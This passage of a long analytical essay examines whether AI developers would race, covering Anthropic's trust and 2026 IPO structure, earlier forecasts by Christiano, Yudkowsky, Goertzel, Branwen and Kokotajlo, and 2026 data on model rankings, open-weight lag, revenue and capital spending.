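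By October 2026 the trust could fill four of seven seats, but one had been empty since May. loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break any resulting tie. The trust's governing agreement was still secret, so outsiders couldn't tell how shareholders might dissolve the trust. The trust itself also had a vacancy. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one trustee had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The rule against financial interests evidently did not stop a trustee from later working for the company.

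Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the seven co-founders a single joint share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. As long as the founders agreed among themselves, they could outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters. Members of the public would get one vote per share. Most of the shares without votes belonged to business partners.

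The trust's majority is less secure than four seats out of seven suggests. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's nominee for one of its four seats, or a decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is on that committee. The trust can therefore count on three seats and the founders on three, and the employees may decide the seventh. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

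OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in 2023, but they overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's rules give its employees a vote. This may turn out to be an effective safeguard, because employees know more about the models than the trustees do, and many joined because they worried about AI. But they also own shares, and Sutskever and Brockman's admission suggests that this can distort people's judgment.

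If enough founders leave, their joint share will disappear and the trust will become the main power. In October its four members were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chair, and a physicist. Mowshowitz thought it looked like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body.

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 public offering and a private sale held at the same time, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google, which is also a supplier, a source of further financing and a direct competitor, bought about $10 billion of stock. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and has offered to lend Anthropic money towards the cost, bought about $1 billion.

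Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash before the offering at $131 billion. The new money brings the total to about $248 billion, less than a third of the company's computing commitments. The payments are due over several years, but most of the money for them will still have to come from customers, lenders or new investors. Shareholders cannot replace most of Anthropic's directors if the company delays a profitable model for safety reasons, but the delay could leave it short of cash for computing it has already agreed to buy.

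In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) sensibly suggested checking whether the people who can pause a release keep that authority after Anthropic misses a revenue target. By early December the shares had traded for only two weeks, so it was too soon to tell.

### What the structures achieved

A defender of these arrangements could reply, with some evidence, that an imperfect restraint is better than none. OpenAI's charitable status gave two attorneys general the standing to object in 2025, and the company dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. An ordinary start-up could have changed its structure without asking them. The restructuring also left the foundation with a stake large enough to support a $25 billion commitment.

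Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have some protection from lawsuits if they put safety ahead of shareholder value. The trust and the founders' votes make it hard for an impatient investor to take over the board. These protections could matter a lot if Anthropic's leaders one day want to stop and their investors don't.

DeepMind's case does little to support the reply, because its founders never got the independent board they wanted. Hassabis may have won some freedom through years of bargaining and his standing inside Google, but that freedom depended on him and on Google's goodwill.

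The reply also depends on investors being the main source of pressure, but removing the profit motive would not have removed the fear that a rival would win. Teams in the race model cut their precautions without any investors, and OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind for researchers when it was a pure non-profit.

Anthropic's position in 2026 was similar. Investors had little formal power over it, but as Mowshowitz read the filing, the company told them it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its AI research. He also concluded that Anthropic would slow its most advanced work only as part of an industry-wide slowdown.

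## Why some expected profitable products to bring rivals

A developer that sells an AI product earns money for its next model, but also shows everyone else how much the technology is worth. Before 2022, several people expected this to bring in competitors, even if the heads of the first laboratories got on well. Some expected a long series of useful systems, each drawing in a few more companies, while others expected one impressive demonstration to set off a rush.

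### Gradual progress and many builders

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson thought it very unlikely. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but no inventor had taken over the world, because people copied and traded these innovations. He expected AI firms to buy, sell and copy each other's improvements too.

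Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be uploaded human brains. That looks less likely now, because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. But his case for many competitors requires only that progress comes in small pieces that other firms can obtain. The debate was about how widely power would spread, so it bears more on the number of leading developers than on how they would treat one another.

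Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, took Hanson's side ten years later. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a continuous acceleration spread across the economy or a large firm was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy grows today. If he is right, AI will have changed the economy, and made some people very rich, before anyone has a system that could take over the world.

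Christiano's argument about investors is the most relevant to competition. He reasoned that if someone could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train a weaker AI that could transform the world, because its owner would earn enormous profits in the meantime.

By the same reasoning, if the final system costs $8 billion, somebody should have built a $4 billion system six months earlier, a $2 billion system a year earlier and a $500 million system two years earlier. The first developer of AGI would then face companies that had been selling slightly weaker systems for years. Even a careful developer would have little room to slow down, because it would lack the long lead that lets a team in the race model take full precautions.

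But gradual progress doesn't guarantee close rivals. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage") lists reasons a lead might grow or shrink even without a sudden breakthrough. A company that keeps its discoveries secret stops others from using them, and a big corporation can lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. But a company that doesn't sell its discoveries gives up revenue, and projects that do sell theirs may overtake it. Spying, leaks and departing staff can also shrink a lead.

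Revenue is a problem for the single-project plan because a careful project that keeps its best systems off the market gives up money it needs to stay ahead.

### Why Yudkowsky expected one project to jump ahead

Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay point by point in September 2021, and the two then argued about it. Their exchange became public that November.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AIs would come before the decisive one, but he argued that a system with 95% of the technology would not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, he said, but chimpanzees don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also couldn't think of a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions.

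Yudkowsky also compared an AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold, even though the two reactors are almost identical in design. He thought an AI project might cross a similar threshold, after which a competitor six months behind would be irrelevant.

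He also argued that regulation and institutional inertia would stop most advances in AI from earning much money. Designing a vaccine already took a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took years. Similarly, a company on the verge of ending the world might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but regulators would still be a few years from approving it. If AI couldn't earn much in the meantime, investors would have less reason to rush into the field, and one laboratory with a strange, powerful prototype could get far ahead of the rest.

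Yudkowsky wrote that if one group recognised the danger and stopped, somebody else would go ahead anyway. He and Christiano both expected other people to want AGI, but they disagreed about whether those people would already be running large, profitable businesses when the decisive system arrived.

### What each expected investors to do

Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to grow into the trillions before AI became powerful enough to transform everything, mostly because investors would hope for future profits, although he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. He expected chipmakers to expand enormously and bid up the price of what they needed. He thought a small team could then no longer surprise everybody, because it would be competing with an industry that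 had spent trillions.

Yudkowsky said that such a boom sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. This is one of the clearest disagreements in the exchange, and investment has since moved a long way towards Christiano's view, as Anthropic's computing commitments show. Christiano gave no date for the trillions, so he wasn't predicting them for 2026. The boom also doesn't settle whether one project could still jump ahead at the end, which was what Yudkowsky cared about most.

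Christiano also said he would find a big leap by one company more plausible if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He thought AlphaGo had looked like a leap because DeepMind put a large team on a problem that individual programmers had been working on.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a testable forecast about products when they discussed Codex, a program OpenAI had just released to help people write code. Christiano called it nearly useless in its existing form. He expected its revenue to climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year, which would bring it to less than $160 million after four doublings. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two, but he expected outsiders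 to imitate it.

Yudkowsky added that if several companies sold such a tool, they might earn much less than it was worth to their customers. He raised this as a problem for settling a bet, but competing hard on price can also leave all the companies short of money, and they are then even less able to delay the next model.

He also conceded that lightly regulated products could make a lot of money. He would have picked coding tools and AI companions as examples of products that could bring a sudden jump in income. He thought that within ten years companions could be a hundred-billion-dollar industry and cause a moral panic. His economic argument was therefore weakest for software, which companies can release without anyone's approval, and software is where the AI companies found their customers.

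Christiano's theory was less accurate about chips. He believed that Nvidia sold its processors at about ten times what they cost, and predicted that competitors would erode this margin. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI, and offered to compare them with shares in TSMC, a chip manufacturer. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his other semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected Google to compete harder with Nvidia for AI customers. Nvidia went on to become the most valuable company in the world, which shows that an established supplier can hold off rivals for years even when its high profits attract them.

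Christiano's forecast is compatible with Naudé and Dimitri's expectation that few teams would compete, because a market can be valuable enough to attract the world's richest companies but too expensive for almost everyone else to enter.

### An AGI Sputnik

Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, wanted to start a rush into AGI. In October 2010 he estimated that 33 people and $25 million over five years could produce an "AGI toddler", which his team could then teach and study. He had talked to several people who could afford this, and they were interested but not confident enough that it would work.

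Goertzel concluded that, barring some luck, he would need an "AGI Sputnik". In 1957 a Soviet satellite had made the world take space flight seriously, and he thought the right demonstration could do the same for AGI, bringing money to OpenCog and many other AGI projects in parallel. But he needed a demonstration to raise the money to build one. LessWrong's *AGI Sputnik Moment* dates the phrase to a 2011 interview, but he was already using it in 2010. The page also notes that the comparison doesn't imply government funding, only an event that would convince non-specialists.

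Goertzel hoped for this but gave no date or odds. He also offered a reason to race when a reader worried about terrorists using AGI. He replied that the "good guys" had the opportunity to get there first and build an AI that would stop harmful ones from appearing. Five years later, OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about DeepMind.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought that progress after a Sputnik moment would be so fast that trying to regulate it would be futile or dangerous. They therefore wanted more safety research, especially open research, beforehand.

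ChatGPT had roughly the effect on investors that Goertzel described. But OpenAI already had Microsoft's backing when it built ChatGPT, so no small, poorly funded project had to break out of the circle he described. The money that followed went mostly to companies building large language models rather than to a wide range of AGI designs like his own.

Others feared what Goertzel hoped for. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* starts from a real event in 2012, when the start-up Vicarious raised $15 million from the philanthropic foundation Good Ventures and Peter Thiel's investment firm, Founders Fund. In the post's hypothetical scenario, this sets off $450 million of similar projects over ten years. If a third of that money went to basic AGI research, it would fund about 1,500 person-years of work. Any project that could show apparent progress would easily raise enough for a few hundred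 more.

This was a hypothetical offered to start a discussion, so it shouldn't be credited as a forecast. The sums now look tiny. The mechanism is still interesting because one funding round would be enough to persuade other investors that the field was worth entering, even without a finished product or a public demonstration.

In 2012, the economist James Miller asked why investors would fund AGI if it might kill them. His book *Singularity Rising* and a related paper examined companies that could earn trillions from AGI but might also destroy humanity or the value of money. A shareholder's profit depends only on the outcomes in which the shares still have value.

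Suppose a company can choose between two research plans that cost the same. The first has a 10% chance of making a fortune and no chance of disaster. The second has a 15% chance of making a fortune and a 10% chance of disaster. Someone who looks only at expected profit prefers the second plan, because shares are worth nothing after either an ordinary failure or a disaster. Investors also want to stay alive, but a small shareholder who refuses to invest hardly changes the chance of disaster if somebody else will supply the money.

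Miller used incentives to explain how investors could fund a dangerous race without being ignorant or unusually reckless. Miller didn't predict when the race would happen or who would be in it.

### Whether GPT-3 would start the rush

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It had learned only to predict the next word in text from the internet, yet it could do arithmetic, translate, and pick up new tasks from a few examples. The computing to train it cost about $5 million, which is a lot for an experiment but very little for a big technology company.

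Two essays from that summer drew opposite conclusions about what the big companies would do. *Are we in an AI overhang* called GPT-3 the first AI system with obvious, immediate and transformative economic value, and predicted that it would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with timelines "measured in months".

In *The scaling hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen (2020) argued that simple neural networks would keep becoming more intelligent as developers gave them more data and computing power. But Branwen thought rival developers were too stubborn to act on this, and that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

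Branwen gave different reasons for each laboratory. Google Brain was too practical and focused on the short term to gamble on an expensive model it might never use in a product. DeepMind believed it had to reproduce the brain's abilities piece by piece, which might take another decade or two. It had enough talent and private code to feel safe from imitators, and Google's money meant it didn't have to hurry.

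OpenAI had no such patron and had to earn the money for its work. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen described a cycle in which larger models would gain new abilities, which would bring in the money for still larger models. Profit mattered to this argument mainly because it would help the leader pull ahead. Google and the others had the money, computers and staff to copy OpenAI fairly easily, but they lacked conviction, and Branwen expected them not to admit their mistake until it was too late.

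Branwen was right for the first few months. By 26 October 2020 nobody else had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. But the rivals later changed their minds. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Branwen reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, that Facebook was releasing one publicly, and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising larger models. Google's largest, PaLM, had 540 billion parameters.

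The overhang essay predicted the direction correctly but got the speed and size wrong. Branwen was right that there would be a delay but misjudged how long it would last. Google moved too slowly to stop OpenAI from taking the lead, though it still became a serious competitor.

In the same follow-up, Branwen next predicted that for two years big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. They would use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and start-ups would produce the striking applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and Google and Microsoft soon followed.

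In a later note, Branwen called this "the most important wrong prediction" of the set and described ChatGPT as a Sputnik moment that panicked the giants into removing their guardrails. Branwen didn't feel bad about the mistake, arguing that nobody can predict such a moment and that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a slightly better model with a convenient website would be.

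That is a fair defence for missing the date, but a less convincing one for the forecast itself. Branwen had asked in 2020 whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a Sputnik moment, and anyone who had followed the subject knew that a sudden rush was possible. In another later note, Branwen answers "Roughly, yes" to the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, but that note was added in October 2025, so it does not count as a forecast.

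There also seem to have been two rushes in these two years, with different causes. Researchers at rival companies started building larger models because GPT-3 and its successors worked, before any of them was a popular product. The companies then rushed to release their models because ChatGPT had found customers. Someone who expected profitable products to bring rivals would have predicted the second rush correctly but expected the first later than it came.

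### Kokotajlo's story, year by year

Most of the forecasts above are about mechanisms, but in August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote an imagined history of the next five years. For *What 2026 looks like*, he imagined 2022 in as much detail as he could, assumed that it had happened, then imagined 2023, and so on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. He also challenged critics to produce an equally detailed story that they had written in 2021 and that had proved more accurate.

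Two of the best-known assessments of Kokotajlo's record come from people with a connection to him. *Introducing AI 2027* was written to launch a later scenario that he led, and it joked that he had got everything right before listing some errors. Collier (2026) interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, but she pressed him on several misses. The verdicts below cover only his predictions about products, investment and competition, and leave out those about propaganda and AI behaviour.

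| Year | What the story described | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models trained on text and images. People pay for chatbots because they are fun. | All four had large models, though many handled only text. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. | Partly right |
| 2023 | Training a top model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue can repay that in about a year. Venture capital pours into start-ups. | Training costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI was earning at a rate of about $2 billion a year by December. | Right |
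| 2024 | Companies stop training much bigger models. Chatbot growth slows, the hype fades and the chip shortage eases. | Companies trained some bigger models, and the chip shortage got worse. | Wrong |
| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. | The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022. | Partly right |
| 2025 | Developers concentrate on making AI systems work for longer before they answer. | They trained agents that could browse the web and work on their own for long periods. | Right |
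| 2026 | AI assistants do lucrative work. New products and start-ups multiply, technology shares soar and chips are scarce again. | Assistants became useful for real work and investment boomed. The chip shortage had never gone away. | Right |

The entry for 2023 deserves the most credit. As Collier notes, few people in 2021 predicted that revenue would cover training costs so soon. But covering one training run is a low standard, because a company also has to pay for staff, failed experiments, the computers that run the model for customers, and the next, larger model. OpenAI's revenue gave investors a reason to supply more money, but it didn't make the company self-sufficient.

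Kokotajlo's biggest mistake was predicting a lull in 2024. He thought models would become too expensive to enlarge further and chatbots would quickly run out of new users. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. In the interview, he said that his story had hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots in 2026, and that the real number was already in the billions. He underestimated how much ordinary people would want the product, as Branwen did in 2022.

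He made a smaller commercial error in imagining assistants that could play video games with their users. He later realised that processing the images would be very expensive and bring in little extra revenue, and told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side. A model's abilities are a poor guide to what a company will sell without an estimate of what the model costs to run.

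Kokotajlo also expected that by 2025 better methods would cut the computing needed for a giant model tenfold, and computing itself would be ten times cheaper. A model that would have cost $1 billion to train in 2020 would cost $10 million. Many more companies could afford to match an old model, so the leaders would have to keep improving their models to have anything special to sell. Even so, he expected most start-ups and small businesses to use software and models from a company like Google, because building their own was too hard. His list of leading developers left out the newly founded Anthropic.

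The story is accurate about money but contains very little racing. Its companies make products, raise capital and compete for chips, but none launches a product early for fear of a rival. Kokotajlo therefore did well at predicting whether products and revenue would set the pace. He made no clear forecast about whether the leaders would hold back for each other or whether rivalry would shorten their safety work.

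### The expectation that governments would race

Other writers thought the important competitors would be countries. The best-known book to argue this was *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had once run Google's business in China. He argued that the main discoveries behind modern AI had already happened, so success would now depend on data, determined entrepreneurs and government support, all of which China had. He called AlphaGo's victories over the best human Go players a Sputnik moment for China.

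Lee described a more commercial race than his book's title suggests. Most of the competitors were companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, which wanted the profit from applying AI throughout the economy. He thought AGI was still a long way off, so he was forecasting competition over the use of existing technology. His book is therefore weak evidence about how developers would behave as they approached AGI.

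*Beyond MAD* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) examined how earlier transformative technologies had affected global stability, considered the possibility of an arms race for AGI and proposed ways to manage it. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, of the AI company GoodAI, warned that progress "may lead to an apparent AI race" among companies, research groups and governments. Both papers treated a race as a danger worth preparing for, but neither claimed to know that governments would be the main racers.

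Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talking about an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Politicians who believed their country had to win might accept less caution, and would find it harder to cooperate with the supposed enemy. If a race did begin, developers would have more reason to neglect safety, and the winner might gain a dangerous amount of power. The warning was conditional, and the part about race talk is hard to test, because people talk about races most when they can already see some competition.

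Branwen was sceptical about a government project, and asked in *The Scaling Hypothesis* how anyone could talk seriously about a military Manhattan Project when the US military didn't even let its programmers use the standard software for training neural networks. Branwen also thought people probably overestimated Chinese AI, because plentiful money for surveillance and online shopping was drawing effort away from other research. By May 2022 Branwen worried that Chinese researchers were becoming secretive as part of an arms race, but still considered China overrated.

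Governments did start to compete. The American restrictions on chip exports in late 2022 came before ChatGPT, so they can't have been a reaction to its success. But they were meant to control who could buy the best chips, while private companies kept building the leading models and deciding when to release them. Forecasters who focused on states were right that national rivalry would matter, but their forecasts were less useful for predicting what would make OpenAI or Google hurry.

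### Surveys and forecasting platforms

The best-known surveys and forecasting questions from before 2022 were about AI's progress, not whether leading developers would race or hold back for one another. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would outperform people at every task. Popular questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, were about when general AI would arrive or how well models would do on particular tests.

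In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published a survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various explanations were, including a superintelligent system that escaped control, a war and deliberate misuse. Respondents who thought a commercial race made each of these more likely could give the same answers as those who thought it had nothing to do with any of them, so the results can't be converted into a probability that companies would race.

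In September 2021, Christiano tried to get more precise predictions from Yudkowsky, telling him that anyone who planned to claim later that events had proved him right had to say in advance what he expected. They discussed bets on Codex's revenue, Nvidia's shares and world economic growth, but did not agree that night on a bet about how many companies would be close to the lead.

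## What the market became after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Five days later Altman announced it had a million users, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023. The model behind it was only a little better than one OpenAI was already selling to programmers, so the surprise was mostly how many people wanted to use it.

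### The winter of 2022–23

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try it only in limited tests. It now feared that people would take their questions to ChatGPT instead of its search engine, which earned most of the company's money. Google declared a "code red", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of Bing, its little-used search engine, with an OpenAI model built in. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "the race starts today", and said of Google in an interview with The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He told the Financial Times that any profit from search was extra for Microsoft, while Google had to defend all of its existing search profit.

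Google's behaviour is better evidence of a race than Nadella's words, because he was promoting a product and a challenger has good reason to call a market a race. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's launch and six weeks before opening it to the public. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Ten days after its own launch, Microsoft limited Bing's users to five questions per conversation because the chatbot behaved strangely in longer ones.

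Bing gained less than one percentage point of the search market over the following year, so the launch failed as an attack on Google's business. Google still reorganised during that year, merging Google Brain and DeepMind under Hassabis in April 2023. A shortage of computing power was one reason for the merger, and *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT as the trigger. Hassabis reasoned, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," though he accepted that AI might damage Google's search business.

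### Who else came in

Meta (formerly Facebook) gave researchers a language model called LLaMA in February 2023, and the files leaked within about a week. In July, Meta released Llama 2 as an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and let most businesses use it for free. The company could give away the kind of product OpenAI was trying to sell because, as Mark Zuckerberg later explained, Meta didn't rely on selling access to models for its income.

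Meta's researchers had been working on large models since GPT-3. Meta released LLaMA less than three months after ChatGPT came out, so it cannot have built LLaMA in response. Musk's xAI, by contrast, started after ChatGPT and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023. SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026.

The Chinese developers became prominent later. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the main open-weight releases by month. Its four entries for 2023 come from Meta and the French start-up Mistral. DeepSeek appears in May 2024, followed by Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu in 2025. Every entry from January to August 2026 is from Zhipu or Moonshot.

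DeepSeek's R1 panicked investors in January 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think investors panicked too early. They write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they argue that two models from the summer of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, can do many of the programming and office tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

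Companies were still entering the market four years after ChatGPT, though entering it is much easier than reaching the top. Amazon, for example, released its first open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

### How many developers are near the top

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines results on office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. By 17 November, Google had nearly caught up, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The table shows each developer's best model. The figure of 65 for Anthropic comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

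| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 17 November | 65 | 62 | 60 |

A one-point gap could easily be noise, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in the October announcement and 59 in the November one. The larger changes are real and happened fast, with Google gaining 10 points in three weeks.

Google's position has been unstable. Its Gemini 3 model led the field in late 2025, but on 10 August 2026 Nolan reported that Google's best released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, which put it sixth or seventh. By October it was third. These ranks are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its index in the meantime.

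A developer deciding whether it can pause without falling behind needs to know the gap in time, and index points do not convert neatly into time. OpenAI's November model scored higher than any model on sale at the end of October. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had reached that level earlier. By release date, OpenAI was about a week behind. The true gap may be longer or shorter, because every developer has unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

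A lead of about a week is far shorter than the single-project plan required.

Revenue also appears to be concentrated in a small group of companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $105 billion in August 2026. It cites an estimate of almost $200 billion for the whole market in generative AI (systems that produce text, pictures or code), so by these figures the two companies took more than half.

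The people who expected a handful of leading developers were right about the top of the market. Three companies were within five points of each other in November, and perhaps half a dozen more were close enough to matter. But a small group does not necessarily cooperate. People who hoped it would assumed that a few leaders could know each other, talk and hold back. The leaders do know each other, and several once worked together, but they still launch competing products within days of one another.

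### How far open-weight models lag

Even if the top three companies agreed to slow down, they would have to consider the developers who give their models away. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures these developers' lag by counting the days from when a proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model became available.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo started 175 days behind, so even a very rich company wasn't guaranteed a competitive model.

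Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a lag based on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only skills useful for computer attack and defence.

| What the lag measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
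| General ability, Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average gap reported in September 2026 | about 4 months | Mozilla |
| Length of task, reported in September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

Kimi's lag grew from 64 to 93 days only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Lags therefore look shortest just after a release, so a lag measured on a single date can be misleading.

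The choice of tests matters even more. Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind the leader on 1 September. By 27 October, Artificial Analysis put the gap at 12 points. Stronger proprietary models had come out by then, but the company had also replaced several tests, and 60% of its index now relied on questions or answers that developers could not see. Open-weight developers may have fallen behind, or the older, more public tests may have overstated their models' performance. Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can compare models fairly over several years, because people design each benchmark for the abilities of its own period.

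The lag is a rough estimate of how long a leading developer's current product would stay exclusive if the developer slowed down. At the 2026 pace, its customers could download a model about as good within three to six months, though rivals that had kept going would by then have better proprietary models.

### Months between releases

OpenAI released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3, GPT-5 nearly two and a half years after that, in August 2025, and GPT-6 a little over a year later. Smaller updates came much faster. In August 2026 OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.6, and by 17 November it had released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2.

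Anthropic kept a similar pace. It released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, then versions 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 by the following October, about one every two months. According to the dates Raschka used to calculate the lags, it released the more powerful Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later.

Companies decide what to call a new version, so these intervals reflect marketing as well as progress. Frequent releases can also mean smaller steps, because a developer that used to save up two years of improvements may now release them as they arrive, without doing the research any faster. The steps still appear substantial, since OpenAI's best model gained five points on the index between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

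Google is an exception. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had not released it by 10 August. Engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delay on Google not giving programming abilities enough priority the summer before, when it was busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT. One described regularly working 60-hour weeks because "it is a race". Google was late despite worrying about its rivals, so release dates can understate the pressure inside a company.

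### Revenue

GPT-3 had earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the company's revenue to an annual rate of $1 billion during 2023, according to You and Bye. Its revenue tripled in 2024.

Revenue is usually given as a run rate, which extends the revenue of a recent period over twelve months. A company can choose the period, and *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) says OpenAI declined to explain its method. Anthropic's quarterly figures are more reliable because it had to file them with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for July to September, twelve times as much as a year earlier.

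| Date | OpenAI, annual rate | Anthropic, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| July–August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| September 2026 | about $50 billion | $68 billion (third quarter times four) |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | not published |

Anthropic's revenue went from less than half of OpenAI's to well above it in about seven months. Customers evidently found it easy to start paying a second supplier or to switch. You and Bye credit Anthropic's rise to coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own, which became much more useful around the release of Opus 4.5.

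Growth then slowed at both companies. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Opus versions, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI's revenue grew 50% in the same quarter and then stopped growing for two months, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The press mostly blames the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That can be only part of the explanation, because revenue had been flat since the end of September and the model came out in mid-November.

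These figures are good evidence that the technology is useful and that a developer with a weak model quickly loses business. They don't show developers' motives, because even a company with no rivals might have grown very fast by selling the first program that could do a day of a software engineer's work.

### Capital spending and debt

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their planned spending for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

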